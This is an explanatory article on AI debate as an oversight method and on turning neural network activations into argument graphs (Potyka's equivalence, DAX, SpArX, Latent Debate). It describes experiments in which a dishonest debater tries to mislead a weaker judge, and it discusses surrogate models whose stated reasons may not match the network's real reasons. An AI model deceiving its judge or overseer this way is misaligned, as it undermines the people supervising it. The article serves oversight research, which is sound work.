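# Constructing symbolic arguments from neural representations for AI debaters

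## What a debate needs and what a neural network provides

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually weaker than either, decides who wins. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules someone wrote. Constructing symbolic arguments from neural representations means turning what such a network computes into claims that debaters can state, support and attack. The methods come mostly from explainable AI, which studies why models give the outputs they do, and from computational argumentation, which treats a dispute as a graph of arguments.

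Suppose a neural network labels a photograph "cat", and one debater has to defend that label while the other attacks it. If they can discuss the photograph, both can point to details such as ears, whiskers or a collar. If they have to argue from inside the network instead, their material is lists of numbers. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe the usual structure, in which a feature extractor turns the image into latent features, each a list of numbers, and a feature classifier uses those lists to rank the possible labels. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is an activation, and the space of all activations that the layer can produce is its latent space.

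A debater who looks inside the network finds numbers, such as 0.83 at position 211. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) describes how a simple network computes them: each neuron multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that squeezes it between 0 and 1. But 0.83 at position 211 is not a claim about anything. Whatever the network has picked up about whiskers may be spread over hundreds of positions, and each of those positions may also help to pick up something else. Such a representation is sub-symbolic, meaning that many numbers carry it jointly and no single number stands for a claim that could be stated. A debate needs symbols, which are discrete units, such as "whiskers", that a debater can name, combine, and reuse with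 the same meaning in the next debate.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge, intended to be a human, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

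A weak judge may be enough for a debate because the judge never has to survey the whole question. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of the prime numbers up to some enormous x. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In an idealised version, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking a proposed solution, and optimal debate extends this to the much larger class PSPACE. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach that limit.

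A debate therefore needs to end in a small statement that the judge can check, and it needs evidence that nobody can fake. Two agents cannot usefully debate a coin flip, for example, if no one ever uncovers the coin. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal pieces of a large question to the judge, but only if the debaters cannot lie about what they reveal.

### The pixel experiment

Dialogue models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real argument, so Irving and colleagues ran their first test without language. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a convolutional network, a common design for image tasks, trained in advance to recognise a digit from a few non-zero pixels chosen at random. One version was given six pixels and identified the right digit 59.4% of the time, while another was given four and was right 48.2% of the time. The researchers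 then froze the judge, because training it together with the debaters would have assumed access to the right answers during the game, and debate is meant to work without that access.

Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one non-zero pixel each until the judge had its six or four pixels. Both debaters used Monte Carlo tree search rather than a trained network. This procedure plays out many possible continuations of a game, here 10,000 per move, and favours the moves that have gone well. Both debaters also had full access to the judge.

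In the main version, the liar had to precommit by naming a false digit before the first pixel and sticking to it. The judge compared only its scores for the two named digits. The researchers played every image against all nine possible lies, averaging three runs per lie to reduce noise from the search, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. In the other version, the liar did not have to precommit and could switch to a different false digit as pixels were revealed. The judge could pick any of the ten digits, and any wrong pick counted as a win for the liar.

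| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | mean of both orders | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | mean of both orders | 74.4% | 88.9% |

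With precommitment, debate raised one judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% and another's from 48.2% to 85.2%. The honest debater won an image only by beating all nine false labels, so the gain was not simply due to the judge choosing between two labels instead of ten. Without precommitment, the gain falls by about half at six pixels and by more than two thirds at four. In the worst case for honesty (four pixels, honest debater first, liar free to switch), the honest debater won 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Later experiments had to test whether honesty keeps an advantage with real questions and human judges.

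Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only non-zero pixels. The best reply to "this is an 8" is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not let the honest debater make that argument.

All of these arguments are pieces of the input. A revealed pixel is a fact about the digit, regardless of which network looks at it. The only neural network in the experiment is the judge, and nobody examines its internals. The arguments are also about the input in the informal game that the authors played with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in words, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge over the whole game. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the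 cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. The authors found lying extremely difficult, though they ran no formal study. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), a descendant of these games, models describe a picture to a judge who cannot see it, and the instructions define a premise as an observation based on the image. Debaters in all of these games can show what is in an image, but not why a particular classifier gave it that label.

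### Arguing from facts that are already symbols

Debate works differently when its material is already symbolic. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Queens, located in, USA". *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes R2D2, a system in which two agents debate whether a given triple is true. In each of three rounds, both agents start at the triple's subject and follow one to three edges of the graph, and the path each agent takes is its argument. In a debate over whether Richard Feynman was an American national, the agent in favor argued that he lived in Queens and that Queens is in the USA. Its opponent cited his Russian ethnicity and the presence of Russian people in Tajikistan.

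The judge is a neural network. It processes each path together with the queried relation and object, adds up the results and outputs a score for the truth of the triple. It does not see who the subject is, so that it has to lean on the paths. The agents learn by reinforcement, which means trial and error with rewards: the agent arguing "true" earns the score that the judge gives to its path taken alone, and the agent arguing "false" earns the negative of the score for its own. (Strictly this is not a zero-sum game, since neither agent's reward depends on what the other one found.)

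On FB15k-237, a benchmark with about 14,500 entities, R2D2 classified 75.1% of triples correctly, against 73.9% for the best of five conventional methods. On WN18RR, a sparser graph, it scored 72.6% against 80.4%, and caught up only after the researchers gave it embeddings (learned lists of numbers for entities and relations) from one of its competitors. To check that the two agents moved the judge's verdicts in opposite directions, they hid one agent's arguments from the judge at test time. Positive verdicts rose by 18.8% when the judge received only the arguments for "true", and fell by 70.2% when it received only the opposing arguments.

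Hildebrandt and colleagues also showed the arguments to 44 people, who judged ten statements from the paths alone. They were right 81.8% of the time, and the majority was right on nine of the ten statements. The majority was wrong about whether a person, whose name they could not see, was a Methodist. The person was Margaret Thatcher, who belonged to two churches in her life, and R2D2's judge also got that statement wrong. The survey is small but still useful, because Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, count the lack of user studies among the crucial gaps in this field.

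People define what every edge in a knowledge graph means, but users still cannot see everything behind a verdict in R2D2. Arguing that Nelson Mandela was an actor, one agent cited his friendship with Naomi Campbell, who had dated Leonardo DiCaprio. This is a weak argument if one knows that the graph lists Campbell and DiCaprio as actors and that friends often share a profession. The judge can hold this information in its embeddings, where a user cannot see it, so part of the reason for the verdict was sub-symbolic even though the arguments were symbolic. Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that quite a few of the paths make no intuitive sense.

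### Arguments as a graph

Several of the methods for neural networks record their arguments in a common format, the bipolar argumentation framework (BAF). A BAF is a graph whose nodes are a finite set of arguments and whose edges are attacks or supports. No argument can both attack and support the same target. In an example from *A Roadmap for Neuro-argumentative Learning* (Proietti and Toni, 2023), one argument concludes that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The observation that Tweety has wings supports this argument, and the objection that Tweety is a penguin, and therefore flightless, attacks it.

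A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) gives every argument a base score, a number from 0 to 1 for its strength before considering the other arguments. A gradual semantics is a rule that computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three arguments. The claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions has a base score of 0.7. The objection that the tax raises costs for households and firms attacks the claim and has a base score of 0.6. The argument that the revenue can pay for renewable energy supports the claim and has a base score of 0.8.

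The quadratic energy semantics first subtracts the attack from the support, which leaves 0.2. It then squares this and divides by one plus the square, which gives 0.04 / 1.04, or about 0.038. Because the support is stronger than the attack, the claim's score rises by that fraction of the distance between its base score of 0.7 and the maximum of 1, to about 0.712. If the attack had been stronger, the score would have fallen by the corresponding fraction of the base score.

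Other rules can give the same argument a different strength. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) compares quadratic energy with DF-QuAD, which omits the squaring. On the same three arguments, DF-QuAD raises the claim's strength by a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, to 0.76. Potyka's rule, which uses the arithmetic of a neuron, gives about 0.74 if both edges have weight one. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) lists more rules. Kori and colleagues require only dialectical monotonicity, which means that a new attacker must never raise an argument's strength and a new supporter must never lower it. Many rules can meet that requirement, and the choice among them could decide a close debate.

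The format also does not specify the content of an argument. Potyka adopts the view of Phan Minh Dung, who founded this branch of research, that an argument is an abstract thing whose role depends solely on its relations to other arguments. A neural network is easy to put into this format because a neuron with incoming and outgoing weights qualifies as an argument. However, this definition does not help a judge who wants to know what claim the neuron represents.

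### From activations to arguments

To get from an activation to a debate, a method has to supply three steps:

1. It has to find units, meaning pieces of the network's computation that stay recognisable from one input to the next.
2. It has to give each unit a claim and a direction: what the unit is evidence of, and whether that counts for or against the answer in dispute. Pointed ears support "cat" against "spaniel" and do very little against "husky".
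3. It has to let the debaters select units and combine them into a case that the judge can follow.

The pixel experiment started with its units and their claims, since each pixel is either bright or not, and the judge's scores supplied the direction. R2D2 got its units and claims from whoever compiled the graph. Nearly all the work in both systems could therefore go into selecting and combining. With a neural network, most of the work is in finding the units and establishing what each one claims, and any mistake in those steps carries over into the debate.

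The most common way to make such a mistake is to argue about the wrong model. Many methods replace the network, or part of it, with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. A surrogate for the cat classifier might be a short decision tree that checks for ears, whiskers and collars. The usual test of a surrogate is its fidelity, which *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines for classifiers as the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same output. Faithfulness is a stronger property that requires symbols to correspond to the states and steps inside the network that cause its output. Suppose the network outputs "cat" whenever it detects a sofa, and that in the test photographs cats lie on sofas and dogs don't. The tree that checks for ears will then match the network's output nearly every time,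 and a debater who cites the ears will identify the animal correctly but give the wrong reason for the network's output.

The literature does not distinguish consistently between faithfulness and fidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that authors use both words for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) gives the name "output faithfulness" to a measure that compares the outputs of the surrogate and the original model, which is fidelity by the definitions above. A high faithfulness score in a paper may therefore mean only that the surrogate and the original usually give the same answer.

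Models that agree on answers may agree less on the reasons for them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this on eleven language models, using one model as a stand-in for another. It compared how strongly each pair of models leaned towards yes or no on a set of reading questions, and found a median agreement of 0.718, where 1 is perfect. It then deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time and compared how far each deletion shifted the models' answers, and agreement fell to 0.451. Deleting sentences shows which parts of the input matter to a model but does not reveal the mechanism, so this is evidence about reasons only in a fairly limited sense. But if models that lean the same way differ in which sentences affect their answers, it would be rash to assume that they share the steps in between.

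*Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a different problem. In several of its tests, a linear surrogate closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. The surrogate missed the small part of the network's behavior that made the network good at its task, and a debate built on such a surrogate would miss it too.

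Existing approaches to the three steps fall into four families:

- Some read arguments directly off the network, as Potyka does when he treats neurons as arguments, positive weights as supports and negative weights as attacks.
- Some cut the latent space into a codebook, a learned finite list of vectors, and train debaters to pick entries for and against the classifier's answer, as in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) and the later work of Kori and colleagues.
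- Some build the symbols into the system that makes the decision, as Thauvin, Herbin and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification*, do with one agent that argues from similar example pictures, another that argues from visible attributes such as the colour of a beak, and a count of arguments that picks the label.
- Some translate the activations of a language model, either into sparse features, which are directions in the latent space that are active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning, or into sentences by means of a verbaliser, a second language model whose training teaches it to describe activations in words.

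## Arguments read directly off neurons and layers

A neural network already resembles an argument graph. Its neurons pass values along weighted edges, and each edge raises or lowers the receiving neuron's activation. If the neurons are treated as arguments and the edges as supports and attacks, debaters can argue about the network itself, and nobody has to invent a vocabulary, train a second model, or hope that a surrogate behaves like the original.

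Arguments read directly off neurons would also be easy to check, much like the prime counts of Irving and colleagues, because a debater could quickly expose any false statement about the computation. Suppose one debater lists the value of every neuron for a given photograph. If the output on the list is wrong, at least one neuron's value does not follow from the values that feed into it. The other debater points to that neuron, and the judge redoes one sum to check it.

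### Potyka's equivalence

Potyka turned the resemblance into an exact result for networks whose neurons use the logistic function, φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to keep their values between 0 and 1. Neurons are the arguments, and the sign of each weight makes its edge a support or an attack. The bias supplies the base score: a bias of 0 gives a neutral score of 0.5, a positive bias gives a higher score and a negative bias a lower one. The final strength σ of an argument a is

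σ(a) = φ( ln( β(a) / (1 − β(a)) ) + Σ w(c, a) · σ(c) )

Here β(a) is the base score of a, the sum runs over all attackers and supporters c, and w(c, a) is the weight on the edge from c to a. The logarithm converts the base score back into the bias, so the formula is the same calculation the neuron performs, written in argumentation notation.

For example, a neuron might have a bias of 0 and two incoming edges, one with weight +2 from a neuron of strength 1 and one with weight −1 from a neuron of strength 0.5. Its base score is 0.5, so the logarithm is 0. The support adds 2 and the attack subtracts 0.5, giving a total of 1.5, so the neuron's strength is φ(1.5), or about 0.82. Without the attack, it would have been φ(2), or about 0.88.

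In a network without loops, one pass from the inputs to the outputs computes the final strength of every argument. The network performs the same calculation, so each argument's strength equals its neuron's activation for every input. Fidelity is therefore perfect by construction, a guarantee that no surrogate has.

The rule a neuron uses to compute its output is also a reasonable gradual semantics for arguments. Researchers in argumentation have listed properties that such a semantics should have, such as dialectical monotonicity. Potyka shows that the neural rule satisfies the lists he considers almost perfectly, and that it gives stronger guarantees than some rules that other researchers designed specifically for argument graphs.

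Potyka extends the rule to graphs with loops, which are common in ordinary disputes. For example, the cases for buying and selling a stock attack each other. The strengths in such a graph must be recomputed until they stop changing. They are certain to settle if the largest edge weight times the largest number of parents any argument has is below 4. In one of his examples, with weights of 0.7 and six parents, the product is 4.2 and the strengths alternate between two states. This problem doesn't arise in feed-forward classifiers, which have no loops, but it would affect anyone joining a trained network to a graph of human arguments, which is one of the uses he proposes.

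He is much less optimistic about using the result to explain networks. He writes that, from the machine-learning side, the connection "does not seem immediately helpful", because the networks are so large and dense that they remain hard to understand. A network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, is small by current standards but has 190,000 edges between its hidden layers alone. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, use a network of this size to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements.

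They also raise a problem with the base score, which is supposed to be the argument's initial strength. A network's parameters start out random, and training then adjusts each bias together with all the weights. No one ever judges the neuron's argument on its merits, so the bias can serve as the base score in the formula, but it doesn't measure the argument's initial strength.

The judge's check on a single neuron has a similar problem. It lets the judge confirm what the network computed, which debaters will rarely dispute. They disagree about why the network labelled the photograph "cat", and learning that neuron 211 supports neuron 14 with a weight of 0.3 does not help the judge resolve that.

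### Choosing which neurons may argue

One way to deal with the problem of size is to leave out most of the network. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general method for this, called DAX, which explains one output for one input at a time.

The researcher first picks the nodes, which can be single neurons or groups of neurons. They include the inputs, the output neuron in question, and some nodes from the layers in between. For images, Albini and colleagues use the filters of the last convolutional layer, each a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The method then draws an influence from one node to another in a later layer if a path in the network connects them.

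The second step turns the influences into attacks and supports. The simplest version multiplies the sending neuron's activation by the weight on the edge. The edge is a support if the product is positive and an attack if it is negative. This gives the same labels as Potyka's rule when activations are always positive, as they are with the logistic function. Other functions allow negative activations, and a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight pushes the target up, so the same edge can be an attack for one photograph and a support for another. A neuron that influences several others contributes a separate argument for each influence, so the graph is a tree with the output at its root. Each argument also gets a strength, which comes from quantities in the network and must satisfy dialectical properties the researcher chose beforehand.

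The last step is to attach something a person can understand, such as a picture, to each argument and to choose a format for the whole explanation. One format is a conversation in which the user asks why and the system replies with the supporting and attacking arguments. *Argflow* (2021), a software toolkit for building these explanations, has separate functions for the visualisations and for presenting them.

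Albini and colleagues report that the explanations take little computation and that people could follow them. They also compared DAX with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score each input feature for or against the output. Participants found DAX easier to understand and more insightful, and they trusted it more. These ratings measure how people respond to an explanation, and a wrong explanation could also score well.

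An argument first acquires a claim with the picture in the last step. The network supplies the activation and the edges, but someone has to interpret the filter. The promise that nothing need be invented therefore holds for the graph but not for its content.

### Neural QBAFs and the choice of groups

Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues (2022), in *Neural QBAFs*, build on DAX and replace activation with relevance as the measure of an argument's strength. Their source for it is layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that works backwards from the output. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its activation. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

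R(i ← j) = z(i, j) / Σ z(l, j) × R(j)

R(j) is the relevance of neuron j, and z(i, j) is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, which is the activation of i times the weight, plus an equal share of the bias. If the neuron in the earlier example is the output, it has a relevance of 0.82 to pass back. Its supporter contributed 2 out of a total of 1.5, so it gets about 1.09. Its attacker contributed −0.5, so it gets about −0.27. These add up to 0.82, and the total relevance stays the same at every layer.

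An edge is a support if its share is positive and an attack if its share is negative. Every base score is 0. Sukpanichnant and colleagues prove that the resulting graphs satisfy twelve dialectical properties and suggest that the graphs may therefore align with human reasoning. That seems generous, because most of the proofs follow directly from the fact that an argument's strength is the sum of positive supports and negative attacks. One of the twelve properties concerns arguments with different base scores, and it holds only because there are no such arguments.

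Using relevance also changes which connections count as attacks. Suppose neuron j counts against "cat" and has negative relevance. A neuron i that makes j more active will normally receive negative relevance too, so the method records i as attacking j. Potyka's graph records the same connection as a support. Both labels are defensible, since Potyka's describes i's effect on j and the relevance-based label describes i's effect on the final answer. A judge who reads "i attacks j" has to know which is meant.

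The experiments are small and show how much the explanations depend on the researcher's choices. Sukpanichnant and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, to explain its labels for three photographs. They explained each label twice, keeping the network and relevance rule the same but changing how they grouped the neurons. They first grouped them by filter, as in DAX. They then used matrix factorisation, an approach from Google that finds groups of neurons that tend to be active together and gives more weight to where in the image something appears.

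For a police van, the two sets of explanations mostly agreed on the background and the van's red stripe, but only the grouping by filter included the siren light among the six strongest arguments. The network labelled the third photograph, of a baby in a diaper, "diaper". With the neurons grouped by filter, the baby was the main support for the label and the diaper counted against it. With the other grouping, the background and the diaper were the main supports and the baby mattered less. A debater who wanted to show that the network had recognised the diaper could choose the second grouping, and an opponent could choose the first, without either of them misreporting a relevance score.

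In the remaining photograph, of a barbell, the grouping by filter produced an argument for "barbell" from the weight plates and a much weaker one against it from the same plates. Sukpanichnant and colleagues reply that, if the explanation is faithful, the inconsistency may lie in the model. Alternatively, the two filters may respond to different things that both happen to be present in the plates. Three photographs are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the authors say more experiments are needed to find out which grouping is more faithful.

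### Merging neurons

In *SpArX* (2023), Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni aim for faithfulness as well as fidelity. They shrink the whole network instead of selecting neurons, then translate the smaller network into an argument graph using the equivalence described above. The smaller network still runs, so one can compare it with the original on the same inputs.

The method shrinks the network by clustering its neurons. It runs a dataset through the network, records each hidden neuron's activation on every example, and groups neurons in the same layer that have similar activations. Each group then becomes one neuron. In the version that Kim and Lee describe, the merged neuron's bias and incoming weights are the averages of the old ones, and its outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.80 and 0.78 and support "cat" with weights of 1 and 0.5. Together they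 contribute 0.80 + 0.39 = 1.19. A merged neuron with an activation of 0.79 and a weight of 1.5 contributes about 1.185, which is nearly the same.

The sum can also hide a conflict. If the weights had been 1 and −0.9, the merged neuron would support "cat" with a weight of 0.1 and look almost irrelevant. That weight correctly describes the net effect, but the merged graph no longer shows that two strong considerations nearly cancelled out, which may well matter in a debate.

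Two measures quantify what the merging loses. Input-output unfaithfulness is the squared difference between the outputs of the original and the small network, summed over all examples. Structural unfaithfulness is the same sum computed between each hidden neuron and the merged neuron that replaced it. If two neurons have activations of 0.8 and 0.6 and their replacement has 0.7, they add 0.01 each. Zero is perfect on both measures. Local versions give more weight to examples that resemble the input under discussion.

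The first measure resembles fidelity but is finer-grained. The second is closer to faithfulness, because a small network that gave the right outputs with quite different internal values would score badly. However, it compares only values and does not test whether a merged neuron has the same effects as the neurons it replaced.

Kim and Lee measured both on the 569-sample breast cancer dataset, using networks with 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers and 100, 200 or 500 neurons in each. They suspected that errors accumulate in deep networks. SpArX groups the neurons in every layer by their activations in the original network, even though merging neurons in the first layer changes the second layer's inputs. Their correction recomputes the activations after each merge and uses the new values to group the next layer's neurons.

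In the network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, the correction reduced input-output unfaithfulness by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104. (They report 26%, which comes from dividing by the smaller number.) Structural unfaithfulness fell by about 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084. They report improvements on both measures for every size of network, although in some layers the structural error still rose sharply because a distortion in one layer grew in the next. The two measures add up different numbers of neurons, so the large gap between their values means little. The more important difference is that the correction reduced the error in the outputs by a much larger proportion than the error in the steps in between.

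Depth also limits how readable the result can be. Kim and Lee define cognitive complexity as the product of the numbers of merged neurons in each hidden layer, which equals the number of chains of argument through those layers. With five merged neurons per layer, two layers give 25 chains and twenty layers give about 95 trillion. Even the smaller graphs may need explaining. Researchers can score how much each argument or edge contributed to the outcome of a QBAF. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues study how merging neurons affects those scores.

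Most networks in this line of work are small, as is typical of the field. Rago and colleagues find that research combining argumentation with machine learning has largely used basic datasets, and that when it used neural networks, they were usually shallow or feed-forward.

### Neurons with several meanings

All of these methods assume that a claim can be attached to a neuron or a group of neurons. But single neurons in trained networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network learns many more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

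A network can classify images correctly even when one of its neurons responds to unrelated features. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 when a photograph contains either whiskers or headlights, while neuron B has an activation of 1 only for headlights. Their weights towards "cat" are +2 and −2. A photograph of a cat activates only A, which adds 2 to the score for "cat". A photograph of a car activates both neurons, and their contributions cancel.

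Suppose someone looks at neuron A's response to many cats and attaches the claim "whiskers" to it. For the photograph of the car, the argument graph will then contain "whiskers" as a support for "cat" with a contribution of 2, and "headlights" as an attack of the same size. The judge can verify that every number is correct, but the photograph contains no whiskers and the network's computation doesn't depend on any. The two neurons together encode the information that this is a car. This is why some researchers look for sparse features instead of reading neurons one at a time.

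Albini and colleagues could reply that they share Dung's abstract view of arguments and that their nodes may be groups of neurons. But a group helps only if it has a clearer meaning than its members. SpArX groups neurons that are active on the same examples, so two neurons that both respond to whiskers and headlights would be merged into one that also responds to both. Merging cannot separate the meanings that a single neuron combines, though it can remove duplicates from a graph.

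### Latent Debate

*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It avoids much of this problem because each argument represents only whether a given part of the model leans towards "True" or "False".

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for each token, called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues give the model a claim, such as "The city of Zhangzhou is in China", followed by the words "The statement is True or False:". They use the hidden states of only the last five or six tokens, because by then the model has processed the whole claim. They leave out the final layer, which directly produces the answer. A model with 32 layers and six such tokens therefore yields 31 × 6 = 186 arguments.

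The next step is to read each hidden state. Every language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to earlier states is called the logit lens. Chen and colleagues keep only the scores for "True" and "False" and convert them into a number between −1 and 1. The number is positive if the state leans towards True and negative if it leans towards False, and its distance from zero shows how strongly.

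They then multiply this number by a weight for the token, and the product is the argument's base score. To find the weight, they delete the token from the text and measure how much the meaning changes. Removing "not" from "Tokyo is not in Japan" changes the meaning a lot, so "not" gets a high weight. A separate text-similarity model measures the change, so this part of the argument's strength does not come from the language model under discussion.

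A QBAF combines the readings. In each layer, the arguments form a chain from left to right, in the order of the tokens. The last argument in each layer also feeds the last argument in the layer above. The one at the top right gives the verdict. At each step the method adds up the final strengths of the arguments that feed into the current one, which gives a sum E, and then applies the rule

σ = tanh(E) + τ · (1 − tanh(|E|))

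where τ is the base score and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose an argument leans slightly towards True with a base score of 0.2, and the arguments feeding into it sum to −0.5. Then tanh(−0.5) is about −0.46. The base score keeps the remaining 54% of its weight, which is about 0.11, and the final strength is about −0.35. The mild leaning towards True has become a clearer leaning towards False.

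The paper introduces a new rule because the usual ones work on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat any support as a reason to go up. If 0.5 is neutral, then 0.3 and 0.2 both lean towards False, and support from the first should push the second further down. Existing rules would often push it up.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B), using 500 claims from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets consist of true and false statements, such as "Apple A5 was created by Google". The other three (TriviaQA, MuSiQue and TruthfulQA) consist of questions, which the researchers turned into claims by adding a right or wrong answer. The table shows how often each method gave the same verdict as the model, averaged over the six datasets.

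| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, chosen at random | 70.5% | 70.8% | 67.8% |
| Average of all hidden states | 80.0% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| Latent Debate without token weights | 80.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Latent Debate | 83.6% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Last token in the highest layer used | 87.0% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

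The headline agreement of up to 97% is the average for Llama-2-13B. It is high, and the method needed no training to reach it. On Mistral-7B, however, Latent Debate is level with a majority vote. On Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of its advantage over a plain average comes from the token weights, which come from the outside model. In later tests on three of the datasets, it agreed with two Qwen models about 91% to 92% of the time.

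The result in the bottom row is harder to dismiss. That method uses only one argument (the hidden state at the top right, one layer before the output), yet it agrees with the model more often than Latent Debate does on two of the three models.

### What the debate adds to the readings

Chen and colleagues answer that a single hidden state is not a fair competitor, because they define a structured surrogate as one that approximates the model's internal organisation as well as its outputs, and a single hidden state has little or no organisation. This aim is reasonable, but the agreement scores measure only the outputs. The experiments include no structural measure like the one in *SpArX*, which would compare the steps inside the graph with the steps inside the model.

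There is reason to doubt that such a comparison would go well. Latent Debate describes a token's hidden state as depending on the states of that token and earlier tokens in the layer below, so states within one layer do not feed into one another. The paper's left-to-right chains, which contain most of its graph's edges, therefore correspond to no step in the model's computation. When the researchers also connected each argument to the same token's argument in the next layer, a connection the model does have, agreement with the model fell from 84.3% to 58.6%. They conclude that their simpler graph combines the readings more effectively. That may be true, but then the edges are there because they help predict the answer, and a debater could not cite one as evidence that one part of the model influenced another.

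The method labels an edge between two arguments by comparing their signs, not by measuring influence. The edge is a support if the signs match and an attack if they are opposite. A label can change during the calculation if an argument's sign flips. The labels don't affect the verdict, because the rule adds up the strengths of attackers and supporters in the same way.

Each argument also contains little information. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a dispute about playing football, in which "The weather forecast says there is no rain today" attacks "We'd better not because it may rain this afternoon". Those sentences conflict because of what they mean, whereas a hidden state contributes only something like "False, 0.3". An opponent has no premise to dispute, and a judge cannot tell whether the reading reflects a fact about Zhangzhou or a tendency to answer "False".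 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these are arguments in a metaphorical sense.

Even the leaning depends on the method used to read it. Critics of the logit lens say that it is unreliable in the middle layers. An alternative, the tuned lens, is trained to bring its readings of earlier layers closer to the model's final output. Chen and colleagues compared the two on three datasets. The tuned lens raised agreement with the model from 86.6% to 93.2%, but it was much worse at revealing when the model was wrong, which is their second use for the method.

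Latent Debate trains a classifier to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict established facts. The classifier uses five properties of the argument graph, such as the number of attacks and the variance of the base scores, measured separately in the lower, middle and upper layers. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Latent Debate scored 0.82 on average, the same as SAPLMA, an earlier detector that trains a small network directly on hidden states. Two methods that look for inconsistency between repeated answers scored 0.65 and 0.59.

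Latent Debate generalized better than SAPLMA, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 when the detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on the other five. This is probably the best result in the paper, but both detectors were close to chance on TruthfulQA.

The strongest sign of a hallucination was disagreement among the base scores, which are the readings taken before the arguments affect one another, especially in the middle layers. This fits the paper's example in which the model accepted the claim that J is the most common letter in English, while many of its hidden states indicated that it was false. The variance of the base scores scored 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the variance of the final strengths. The average scored 0.74 before the debate and 0.64 after it, and the number of attacks scored 0.58. So the information about errors was mostly in the base scores, and combining them into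 a verdict seems to have removed some of it.

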